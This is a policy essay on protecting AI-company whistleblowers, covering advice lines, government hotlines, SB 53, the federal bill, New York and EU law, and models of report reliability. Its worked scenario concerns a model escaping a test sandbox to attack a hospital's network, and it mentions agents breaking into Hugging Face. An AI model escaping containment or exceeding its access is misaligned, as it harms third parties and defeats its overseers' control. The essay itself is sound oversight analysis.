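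In an anonymous call, the staff help Tom refine his question to ask which considerations should decide whether a lab publishes, and what leading labs have done. Tom suggests asking two researchers, and the staff know a third. The researchers promise confidentiality before they see the question, and the staff gather their answers over three weeks. Tom then uses the advice to persuade his team to change its policy.

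Tom never names his company or shares a document, so the experts never see any documents. This would limit how much they could help the engineer. She could ask what sort of behaviour in a transcript would worry a biosecurity specialist and how common it is, but she would have to compare the answer with her own transcripts. AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right.

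The launch post suggests that someone at OpenAI could have asked which exit terms are standard in Silicon Valley and which might be illegal. This is a good example because the question reveals no secrets and a lawyer could answer it well. But some of OpenAI's exit papers expired after seven days. AIWI says it will try to answer faster when necessary, but an answer that took as long as Tom's would have come too late.

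If an employee is still worried after getting the answers, AIWI helps her find a specialist support organisation with legal privilege, so she can discuss confidential details with its lawyers in relative safety. Where the law permits, AIWI also introduces the experts to that organisation. AIWI's page on the service gives no usage figures.

### Fewer leaks

Frazier's argument is mainly about what the employee needs. Bullock and Arnold (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI writing in their own names, argue that companies should want a hotline too. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, they recommended a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, with set procedures for receiving, processing, sharing and acting on disclosures.

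Bullock and Arnold argue that if a government office received whistleblowers' information, companies would know it was being handled securely, with less risk of trade secrets reaching competitors. Whistleblowers could be more confident that someone would use their information, which would make the personal risk easier to justify. The state could also respond faster. Without such an office, Bullock and Arnold expect no clear chain of command for the information, so officials may ignore something critical. They see the uncertainty about future AI risks as a reason to build the capacity early.

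The benefit to companies depends on what employees would do without a hotline. *Launching Third Opinion* warns that some may leak a concern publicly just to find out whether it is well founded. A company is clearly better off if they call an official who has a duty to protect trade secrets. SB 53 already offers companies some of this protection. It exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and requires the Attorney General to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety and security before passing reports on, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

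A company might reply that most worried employees say nothing, so a hotline would bring the government reports that nobody would otherwise have made. Those reports would be good for the public, but some companies would not welcome them. Bullock and Arnold offer no data on how many leaks a hotline would prevent, so their argument should appeal most to a company that already expects leaks. OpenAI, for example, had little reason to assume that its staff would keep quiet after Vox published the company's exit papers.

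California's Attorney General already runs a general whistleblower hotline that refers calls to the appropriate authority, but it isn't obvious which authority should receive a strange transcript from an unreleased model. LawAI also notes that the law doesn't require the state's channels to offer anonymity or confidentiality, so they fall well short of what Bullock and Arnold proposed.

### False alarms and false comfort

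A hotline that doesn't require proof will attract unfounded reports. Some callers will misread ordinary behaviour and others will have a grudge. If the AI Office's three readers spend their week on these reports, they may miss a serious one.

Supporters can answer that advice reduces the number of unfounded reports, since an employee who learns that her transcripts are ordinary has no reason to report them. AIWI says it shares the companies' interest in preventing "boy who cried wolf" cases, in which someone leaks a concern that turns out to be unfounded. But advice can prevent these cases only if employees ask for it first, which they are not required to do.

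False comfort may be a bigger problem. An expert who sees only a general question may say that the behaviour is common, and the engineer may then drop a concern that the transcripts would have justified. Hardly anyone would learn of that mistake, whereas people complain about false alarms. AIWI's guidance suggests asking experts what would make a behaviour more or less worrying, which should help because the engineer then knows what to look for next.

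### Callers without cover

Hotlines can also encourage uncertain people to take a risk the law doesn't protect them from. Under SB 53, employees need only good faith to use the internal process, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. LawAI points out that an employee who reports honestly, fails the stricter test and then loses her anonymity has no retaliation claim under SB 53. The law doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify who made a report, and LawAI expects that they will often be able to, especially if only a small group can use the process.

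The EU has a similar gap. Since 2 August 2026 the Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and may reveal a violation. The AI Office also welcomes reports of dangers that break no rule, but the Directive may not protect the people who send them. According to AIWI, the Directive covers only people whose contracts come under EU law. An engineer in California can use the AI Office's reporting tool, but for protection she would have to rely on anonymity or, if her information shows that the company misled its shareholders, possibly on the SEC's whistleblower programme.

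Supporters can reply that anonymous callers need less legal protection, and that a good advice line keeps them from revealing anything that could get them into trouble. This argument holds up fairly well for Third Opinion, although a court could still force AIWI to hand over conversations it had not yet deleted. That is one reason AIWI tells users to leave out personal and confidential information. The argument is much weaker for an intake line, because the most useful evidence often identifies the sender. Lawmakers who want uncertain employees to use an intake line should probably protect anyone who meets its conditions for reporting.

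### Who runs the line and what they can do

An employee may not trust a process that her employer runs. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's channels go through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. SB 53 seems to allow this, since it requires a "reasonable" process without saying who should run it. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends a channel independent of executives and company lawyers, ideally under the board's control, with an option to report to the board directly.

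An advantage of internal channels is that the people who receive a report can check the model's logs the same day, without confidential information leaving the company. AIWI also argues that a strong government channel pushes companies to improve their own, presumably because employees can otherwise take their concerns elsewhere. Outsiders can't easily check whether companies are making these improvements. *Call on AI Companies*, a post urging companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, argues that without published policies and outcomes, the public cannot tell whether internal systems protect anyone. SB 53's quarterly reports don't solve this because they go to directors.

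A government hotline is of limited use if the officials who answer it can't act on what they hear. California's Attorney General would be unable to act on dangers that break no law, and according to LawAI, no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A California hotline could still give advice or look for patterns across reports, but the reports it took in would often lead to no action.

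The AI Office is better placed because, since August, it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate a model itself. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, some of them about safety, security and independent evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These powers exist to enforce the AI Act, so they may not cover every danger that people are invited to report through the whistleblower tool. But the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which should cover many of a safety engineer's worries.

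Staff may be the tighter limit. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and 40 people work on AI safety across the AI Office (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). They could probably follow up a few serious reports in depth, but they would struggle with a steady flow of odd transcripts. Even so, if an engineer in San Francisco is worried about something that breaks no Californian law, the regulator best able to investigate it may be in Brussels.

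## The case for protecting the employee, and where the law draws the line

Disclosure duties depend on someone noticing when a company breaks them, and hotlines need callers. Some campaigners therefore want to protect employees first. They argue that even with disclosure rules and hotlines, people who know about a problem will mostly keep quiet if they could lose their job or savings by speaking up.

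The leading advocate of this view in Congress is Chuck Grassley, the Republican senator who questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements in 2024. His office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI employees from telling the federal government what they know. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, also from his office, reports that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit that campaigns for whistleblowers, wrote to the Senate committee in charge of the bill to support it.

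AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, and two co-authors argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) that lawmakers usually write these protections too late. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the fraud at Enron, and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis. With AI, they say, Congress already knows how companies keep their staff quiet and doesn't need to wait for a catastrophe.

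The evidence that protection brings people forward is weaker than its advocates suggest. Ganz and Koch's guide to AI whistleblowing law notes that in other industries, whistleblowers bring 40% of fraud to light and internal audits only 16.5%. This shows how much insiders see, but not that legal protection led them to report it. Many AI hazards, unlike fraud, also break no clear law. According to the guide, the main deterrent to potential whistleblowers is the belief that nobody will act. If so, protection alone won't bring many people forward, and Ganz and Koch accept that an agency with the power to act is equally important.

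### What counts as a reasonable belief

Whistleblower laws usually protect an employee who turns out to be wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. Ganz and Koch take this to mean that a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed the same in her circumstances.

Comparing an employee with people of similar expertise helps some employees and hurts others. A recruiter who sees a log full of failed connections to outside servers might reasonably take them for an escape attempt, but a security engineer who knows that the test software produces them every night could not. With frontier models, though, experienced people often disagree about what a log means. That should help the employee, since she only has to show that a competent colleague could have read it the way she did.

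She also doesn't have to believe that the harm will happen. If she thinks a model has a one-in-twenty chance of disrupting a hospital, she can reasonably believe it is dangerous while expecting nothing to go wrong. But her belief has to be about what the statute names, such as a violation, a danger or a catastrophe, and what the statutes name differs a great deal.

### One worry, put in four ways

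Suppose a tester at a large frontier developer fears that a new model could get out of its sandbox, the closed network where the company tests its hacking skills, and break into other people's computers. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face in July 2026, so the fear is realistic. She tells her manager, who does nothing, and then writes to a government agency. She could say any of the following:

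1. Unease: "Something about how this model behaves in the sandbox bothers me."
2. A pattern in the logs: "In 30 of the last 200 runs, the model tried to reach addresses outside the sandbox, and it is happening more often."
3. A specific likely failure: "The server that downloads software for the sandbox has a flaw this model knows how to exploit. In Monday's test it will probably get out, and it could reach a hospital's network."
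4. A breached written commitment: "Our published safety framework says that we cut the sandbox off from the internet for these tests. We haven't."

The table compares the laws, assuming that each one covers her contract. The entries are interpretations of the legal texts, not court rulings.

| What she reports | California, any employee | California, "covered employee" under SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) | New York Labor Law section 740 | EU Whistleblower Directive |
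|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unease | No | No | No | No | No |
| Pattern in the logs | No | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Specific likely failure | Only if it also breaks a law | Only if she can reasonably fear a catastrophe | Probably | Probably | Probably, if the AI Act applies to the model |
| Breached written commitment | Yes | Yes | Only if it also breaks federal law or leaves a substantial and specific danger | Probably, from January 2027 | Yes, if the commitment carries out a duty in the AI Act |

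None of these laws protects an employee who is merely uneasy. The tester doesn't yet believe anything definite, so a court has no belief to test for reasonableness. Even Ganz and Koch keep the reasonable-belief test, though they ask for more than any of these laws provides. An employee with a vague concern therefore has to rely on anonymity, an adviser outside the company or her employer's own promises.

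### California's high bar for danger

SB 53 handles the broken commitment well, since section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a departure from the published framework.

The warning about Monday's test is a harder case. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. The kind of event the tester fears would qualify, because the law's list includes both cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But she would also need reasonable grounds to fear more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. That is hard for her to judge, because she knows about software but not how many patients die when a hospital's computers fail.

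LawAI points out that, as worded, the law sets a reporting threshold that excludes a risk of 49 deaths. All the harm must also come from a single incident, so a model that threatened hundreds of people through separate channels at different times might not qualify. LawAI calls the death threshold unprecedented and worries that employees who can't work out whether a risk meets it will say nothing. Oddly, under California law, the tester is safer reporting that her company published a revised framework a week late than reporting that its model may attack a hospital.

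She must also be a covered employee, whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI says that a broad reading could cover a large share of a company's staff, including everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide which reading applies. The tester would probably qualify, but the technician who maintains the download server, and who may understand the flaw better, might not. LawAI does see an advantage in the limit, because people with these jobs are likely to send better-informed reports.

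The law also limits whom a covered employee can tell about a danger that breaks no rule. She can tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. LawAI thinks "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. SB 53 also doesn't explicitly protect her if she goes public, even when the danger is imminent.

### The federal bill's lower bar

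The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports of AI-related violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone acquire an advanced model, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths or computing threshold, and would apply to almost any employer, from OpenAI to a bank that builds its own AI tools.

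Sayidali and colleagues say that federal whistleblower law, which covers government employees, has used the "substantial and specific danger" standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. The warning about Monday's test should meet the standard because the tester can name the flaw, the likely sequence of events and the people at risk. The log pattern is more doubtful, since she can't yet say what will go wrong or for whom.

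The wording has two weaknesses, though. The bill covers a *failure* to deal with a danger, so a court would first examine the company's response. When the tester first tells her manager about the flaw, the company hasn't had time to respond, and a hostile lawyer could argue that she wasn't yet reporting a failure. Her case is stronger by the time she writes to the agency. A court might well protect the earlier report too, but Congress could remove the doubt by covering the danger itself.

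The bill also gives the tester less protection than California law for reporting the broken commitment, because the only legal violations it covers are federal. A company that departs from its framework violates SB 53, which is a state law. The tester would therefore have to argue that the open internet connection is itself a substantial and specific danger, or that the company misled investors about it.

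The U.S. Senate text sets a low bar for security lapses. It covers any lapse that "could potentially allow" a person to acquire a state-of-the-art system by theft or other means, and the danger need not be substantial or specific. If the hole in the sandbox could also let someone steal the model, even the log pattern might be enough. An employee who goes to the government might therefore be better protected for reporting a risk of theft than for reporting that the model could hurt someone.

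### New York and the EU

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, already protects private-sector employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that the law covers significant harm to even one person and, unlike California's, protects contractors. An employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her supervisor before going to a public body, with exceptions including imminent and serious danger.

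The tester's warning fits section 740 fairly easily because it involves a hospital. If the model could reach only a software company, and the worst outcome were stolen data, she would struggle to call that a danger to public health or safety. The federal bill might still cover her, because it includes national security. As for the broken commitment, New York's own framework duties begin when the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Section 740 should then protect someone who reports a breach of those duties. But most frontier developers are headquartered in California, so section 740 helps only some of their staff.

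The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of law and defines them broadly. It includes reasonable suspicions about breaches that have happened or very probably will, and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it. The AI Act's duties on systemic risk include keeping the most capable models secure, so the tester could present the flawed server as a likely breach without having to estimate casualties. The company's best answer is probably that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which could defeat her claim if the model is new and unreleased.

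The Directive also protects more people than the American laws do, including shareholders, volunteers, unpaid trainees, and colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report. LawAI thinks American law's lack of protection for relatives matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. In some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, the Directive also protects people who go to the press. Ganz and Koch don't recommend protecting disclosures to the press in the United States, where they say it has no precedent.

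### Proving retaliation and getting paid

If the company fires the tester, she has to show why, but the company has the emails and can usually offer another reason. Ganz and Koch recommend a two-step test. The employee must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, even if it wasn't the only cause. The company then loses unless it proves by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. The federal bill adopts this test by borrowing the burdens of proof from an aviation whistleblower law, and SB 53 also shifts the burden to the employer. Ganz and Koch would go further and presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation.

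Under the federal bill, the tester would first have to complain to the Department of Labor. That complaint follows the aviation law's procedures, which allow only 90 days. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions a six-year limit, but that limit applies to the lawsuit, and it drops to three years from when she learns the relevant facts. An employee who relied on the six-year figure could easily miss the 90-day deadline.

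If she wins, she gets her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. But if a court counted only cash as pay, the doubling would do little more than make up for her lost equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Twice the cash portion for a year would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000, about what the engineer would normally have made.

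Sayidali and colleagues say the current bills leave it unclear whether taking back equity an employee has already earned counts as retaliation, and they want Congress to add a sentence saying that it does. Grassley's bill already forbids an employer to discriminate "in any other manner" and covers former employees, so shutting someone out of a share sale, as OpenAI threatened to do, ought to count. It is harder to decide how much the shares are worth when no market sets their price, and Sayidali and colleagues fear a court might treat any figure as speculative. Ganz and Koch are more optimistic in their guide, because they think past cases make recovery likely. Requiring the company to return the shares themselves, and to let the employee sell them when others can, would avoid much of the argument over their value.

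The bill offers nothing specific to employees on work visas. An H-1B worker's 60-day grace period after losing her job would usually run out well before the 180 days she must wait to go to court, so she could win her case long after she had to leave the country. Ganz and Koch propose temporary permission to stay for anyone with reasonable cause to believe the conduct she disclosed took place. They also want courts to be able to order an employer to reverse a punishment while the case continues, which may help someone on a visa more than damages would.

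California lets employees ask courts for such orders, but its fines for retaliation are small. LawAI notes that a company can owe up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules but only $10,000 for retaliating against the person who reported it. The employee's own lawsuit is probably a bigger deterrent than the fine.

### Unpaid testers and people paid to find problems

The federal bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, including the contractors frontier developers often hire for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). But the U.S. Senate text defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work, so an academic who tests a model for free has no employer under the bill. The company can punish her by closing her account.

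Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to lose access. But they worry that companies will use the same terms against a researcher who finds something inconvenient, and they point out that the SEC has rewarded outsiders for years. Protecting outsiders would take more than widening the definition to include them, because reinstatement and back pay don't help a researcher who had no job or salary at the company and needs her access restored.

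Evaluation companies have a similar problem, since a developer that dislikes their findings can decline to renew the contract. Ganz and Koch suggest that laws should protect "persons" instead of "individuals", because in federal law a person can be an organisation.

Employees whose job is to find problems can also lose protection. If the tester's job is to report flaws in the sandbox, her employer may say she was only doing her work, not blowing the whistle. Lawyers call such reports "duty speech". Sections 1102.5 and 740 protect employees whether or not reporting is part of their duties, but the federal bill doesn't mention the issue. Some federal civil servants face a harder test when they report as part of their job. According to a press release carried by Capitol Releases, Grassley and the Democrat Ron Wyden have a separate bill that would let those employees use the ordinary "contributing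 factor" test. Grassley could put similar language in his AI bill, where it would help the safety researchers and red-teamers most likely to notice a dangerous model.

### Punishing the agreement before it silences anyone

Under the federal bill, no contract can waive its protections, and companies can't force a dispute into private arbitration. If a company sued the tester over a protected report, it should lose. Sayidali and colleagues object that this helps her only after she has spoken. While she is deciding, she has a signed agreement to keep quiet and the prospect of a long lawsuit that she might eventually win. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

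It may achieve little if courts refuse to enforce such a clause. If the agreement keeps the employee silent, the company has no reason to sue, and no judge reads the agreement. The company also loses nothing by including a clause it knows is unenforceable.

The SEC dealt with this problem through Rule 21F-17, which it adopted under Dodd-Frank. A company breaks the rule just by imposing an agreement that would stop someone from reporting to the SEC. The SEC can bring a case on the document alone, without finding an employee who was silenced, proving what she would have said or waiting for the company to threaten her. Even a former employee with no safety concern could provide the evidence by handing over her exit papers.

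Sayidali and colleagues want the same approach for AI. They report that the SEC brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. They also admit that companies keep writing such agreements because the agreements still work, so the penalties have not solved the problem. And the rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible breaches of securities law.

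An AI version would need an agency to enforce it. Grassley's bill relies on employees to bring their own complaints after retaliation, and it assigns no agency to check contracts. Congress would have to choose one, perhaps the Department of Labor, and give it the power to fine companies for the wording of their contracts alone.

### Employers' objections

Companies can reasonably worry about their secrets. To explain the flaw in the sandbox, the tester has to describe how the company secures its tests and what an unreleased model can do. The American laws reduce this risk by restricting whom she can tell. The federal bill protects reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not to journalists or rival companies. Of these protected channels, Congress is the most likely to leak because she could choose any member, and a company might fairly ask for rules on how members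 handle technical details.

The bill may give employers more protection than its sponsors intended. It covers only a "lawful act", and a tester who reports a danger that breaks no law seems to fall outside the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The company could then argue that revealing its secrets was unlawful, so the bill doesn't protect her. A court might reject this argument because it would defeat the purpose of covering dangers that break no law, but she can't be sure of that when she decides whether to report. Ganz and Koch would give people immunity from civil and criminal liability for any protected disclosure, which would remove this uncertainty.

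Employers may also expect weak claims. Someone who sees a bad performance review coming could email the Attorney General about a safety concern, then sue when the company fires her. Several of Ganz and Koch's proposals would make this more attractive. The 90-day presumption would cover her, her motive wouldn't matter, and the company would have to pay her legal fees if it lost but could never recover its own if it won.

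The reasonable-belief test should remove the most baseless claims, and a company that recorded the poor performance before the email has a good chance of proving that it would have dismissed her anyway. Ignoring motive also makes sense, because a sandbox can have a security hole even if the person who found it holds a grudge. The objection about cost is harder to answer, because a company can win and still pay lawyers for years. That expense seems tolerable for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, but Grassley's bill would also cover a ten-person start-up. If Congress adds the 90-day presumption, it should probably apply it only to large developers.

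### Where the federal bills stood in December 2026

Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

In June 2026, he and the Democrat Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the bill as one it must pass. But according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a Senate vote to begin debating its version failed on 14 July, and the Senate had not returned to the bill by mid-November. The House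 passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, and committee staff then began negotiating a compromise.

Negotiators can still add measures to that compromise. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had approved adding three bills on chip exports and that the final text could appear within days. Grassley's amendment could become law the same way, but its inclusion had not been publicly settled before the text came out.

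The Great American AI Act, a 269-page bipartisan draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June, included its own whistleblower protections. They then split it into 11 bills for different committees, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The part on frontier safety became the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) describes in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* as a proposal for audits and transparency reports. Saxena lists its main duties as publishing information, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and accepting independent review. That list doesn't include whistleblower protection, so supporters of the draft's employee clauses may have to get them restored.

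The FRONTIER Act could still change what employees can safely report. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It would leave general laws in place, so sections 1102.5 and 740 should survive. SB 53's protection for covered employees is less secure because it relies on definitions written for duties that the FRONTIER Act would displace. Trahan's rewrite should reduce that risk, since it would leave stronger state laws in place. If the final version made safety frameworks binding under federal law, a company that broke its framework would also commit an "AI violation" under Grassley's bill. The tester could then report the open internet connection without showing that it was dangerous.

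Like the FRONTIER Act, Grassley's bill and the defence bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed them by 3 January 2027. Grassley will then lose his committee chairmanship to the new majority, but several Democrats, including Coons and Amy Klobuchar, sponsored his bill from the start and could reintroduce it with him.

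## How much a vague report tells the person who receives it

Even if Congress fully protected the engineer and she sent her few strange transcripts to a regulator, an official would still have to decide whether to investigate. Supporters of fixed rules expect most reports like hers to be false alarms, while supporters of hotlines expect some to be the earliest warning anyone gets. They could easily both be right. The official's decision depends on how much more often people report hazardous projects than safe ones.

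Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, turns those rates into an answer. The official starts with the share of projects that are hazardous, then works out what fraction of the reported projects are hazardous. With H for a hazardous project, S for a safe one and R for a report, the rule is:

P(H | R) = P(R | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(R | H) × P(H) + P(R | S) × P(S)]

The left side is the probability that a project is hazardous, given that someone has reported it.

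### A thousand invented projects

All the numbers in this example are invented. An official oversees 1,000 AI projects, 2% of which contain a serious hazard. Through an open channel, the official receives a report from 60% of the hazardous projects and 10% of the safe ones. Under a fixed rule, where people report only breaches of a named duty, the official receives one from 30% of the hazardous projects and 0.5% of the safe ones.

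| | Open channel | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous projects reported | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Safe projects reported | 98 of 980 | About 5 of 980 |
| Chance that a reported project is hazardous | About 11% | About 55% |
| Hazards nobody reports | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) |
| Hazards found with 11 investigations | About 1 | 6 |
| Hazards found with 110 investigations | 12 | 6 |

An official who investigates reports from the open channel will find nothing wrong eight or nine times out of ten. He will need about nine investigations to find one hazard, compared with about 50 if he picked projects at random. Under the fixed rule he would need two, but more than twice as many hazards would go unreported as reported.

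The official finds six more hazards with the open channel than with the fixed rule, but has to do 99 more investigations, or about 17 for each extra hazard. That is well worth doing if the hazard could kill people and an investigation takes an afternoon. If each investigation takes a skilled team a month, the official may not have the capacity for the extra work. An official who can do only 11 investigations does much better under the fixed rule, and the open channel becomes the better choice only when there is capacity for about 55. The capacity of the EU AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit is probably closer to 11.

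The reporting rates can also change. If an advice line prevented four in five unfounded reports, the reporting rate for safe projects would fall from 10% to 2%. A report would then raise the probability of a hazard to 38%, provided the line didn't also discourage people with real concerns. Legal protection could make reports less informative. If it raised reporting to 80% of hazardous projects and 30% of safe ones, a report would mean only a 5% chance of a hazard. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which protection led participants to report more misbehaviour, as expected, but did not produce the predicted gains in detection and deterrence. Unfounded claims and less informative reports only partly explained this result.

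Nobody has good estimates of these rates for AI developers. Existing hotlines publish substantiation rates, which correspond to the 11% in the example, but these don't show how many hazards went unreported.

### What a second report adds

Suppose each project has a second person who reports with the same odds and decides independently. If both report, the chance of a hazard rises to about 42%. Of the 1,000 projects, 17 would get two reports, and about seven of those projects would be hazardous. An official who investigated only those 17 would find slightly more hazards than the fixed rule catches. This is a strong argument against the complaint that vague reports are noise.

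This holds only if the reports are independent, and the engineer's colleagues read the same transcripts, use the same test software and talk to her at lunch. If a colleague reports only because she told him about her worry, his report leaves the chance at 11%. If he copies her half the time and judges for himself the other half, the two reports raise it to only about 15%. Two reports from different companies are probably stronger evidence than five from one team. An official should ask the second caller how he learned of the problem before treating his report as confirmation.

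*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a model of reporting in Britain's National Health Service, also treats support from colleagues as a sign that a report is genuine. In the model, investigating every report would not be worthwhile. The decision-maker accepts reports of the gravest violations without colleagues' support, because outsiders can verify them, and dismisses reports of trivial ones however many colleagues agree. Support matters for the cases in between, where most vague concerns about AI would fall.

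But colleagues may stay silent even when they agree. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an abuser whose potential victims are each more willing to report if they expect others to report too. When the punishment is heavy, the abuser also has a reason not to add a second victim. Someone with a true complaint then expects to be the only one reporting, and in the extreme case reports become almost uninformative. The fear of reporting alone applies well to AI, but the abuser's incentive to avoid a second victim applies poorly, because when one tester finds a flaw, another is more likely to find it too.

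Requiring two reports before acting can discard a lot of good information. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed workers at a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer, with about seven respondents per team in the relevant sample. They estimated that 40% of teams had at least one worker whom a supervisor had sexually harassed. Only 8% of those teams had a second such worker, so a two-complaint rule would have missed the other 92%. A dangerous AI model is less likely to have only one witness, but it can happen if only one person on a team understands a particular evaluation.

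### Takáts and the cost of staying silent

The economist Előd Takáts explains how people can end up reporting so much that their reports stop being useful. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models banks, which have to tell the government about transactions that might be money laundering. He makes five main assumptions:

- The bank's report is crude. It can flag a transaction, but it can't convey everything it knows about the customer.
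- The government fines the bank if it fails to report a transaction that later proves to be laundering. It never fines the bank for reporting an innocent one.
- The bank is never certain, so any transaction could be laundering.
- The bank has to spend money on monitoring before it has anything to report.
- Nobody can check afterwards how suspicious the transaction looked at the time.

A bank that sees nothing suspicious still faces a small risk of a fine if it keeps quiet. It will report the transaction anyway if

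F × I₀ × β₀ > c

where F is the fine, I₀ is the chance that the government uncovers laundering nobody reported, β₀ is the chance that a transaction that looks innocent is laundering after all, and c is the cost of filing a report.

The same calculation applies to an AI company that must report dangerous projects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of its projects are hazardous and its safety test is right nine times in ten. A project that passes still has about a 0.2% chance of being hazardous. If the regulator would discover half of all unreported hazards and a report costs $1,000 in staff time, the company should report every project, including those that pass, once the fine exceeds about $880,000. If the company has 1,000 projects, the regulator then receives 1,000 reports, and each reported project has a 2% chance of being hazardous, the same as before the regulator read any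 reports.

In Takáts's model, very low fines don't work either, because the bank would rather pay an occasional fine than pay for monitoring. With moderate fines, it monitors transactions and reports only those that look suspicious. Prosecutions therefore rise and then fall back to their original level as fines increase from zero. The highest fines leave society worse off than no fines, since the bank pays for monitoring and filing that help nobody. If filing is too cheap compared with monitoring, there may be no fine that works well, because any fine high enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything. Takáts's remedies include lower fines, a temporary exemption from fines for banks with good reporting records, and a fee for each report. He also finds that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government investigates serious harm harder and the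 bank is already more likely to be caught.

The evidence from banking is mixed on whether pressure to report makes reports less informative. Takáts found American trends in fines, reports and prosecutions consistent with his model. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that in most countries reporting had increased while the quality of the information fell, but that the Netherlands had avoided this problem. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones.

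Takáts's model of false alarms fits voluntary hotlines poorly, because nobody fines an engineer for failing to call one, and calling may cost her far more than $1,000. She is more likely to report too little than too much. The model doesn't count against clear rules either. Takáts sets aside the reports that banks must file on every cash transaction above $10,000, because the government can check afterwards whether the bank complied.

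The risk of over-reporting is greatest when a duty is vague and the penalty for not reporting is heavy. S. 5601, the Senate bill on defence contractors, has an open-ended reporting duty, and a company afraid of losing its Pentagon business might forward every odd test result. California's list of four kinds of incident makes this less likely. Requiring individual employees to report anything worrying would give thousands of people the same incentive to over-report.

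An AI developer also differs from Takáts's bank in ways that should reduce overreporting. A report could delay a launch or expose a secret, so the developer may lose many times the value of the staff time. The engineer can attach her transcripts, and an official with a secure inbox can ask her questions, so they can communicate in more detail than in Takáts's model. That helps only if someone has time to read what she sends, and a large number of defensive reports would use up that time.

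### Acting on a report without exposing the reporter

If the official visits only after a report, the company learns from his visit that somebody reported. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) model this problem with three people. The first may misbehave, the second sees what the first does, and the third decides whether to intervene but can't verify the second's report.

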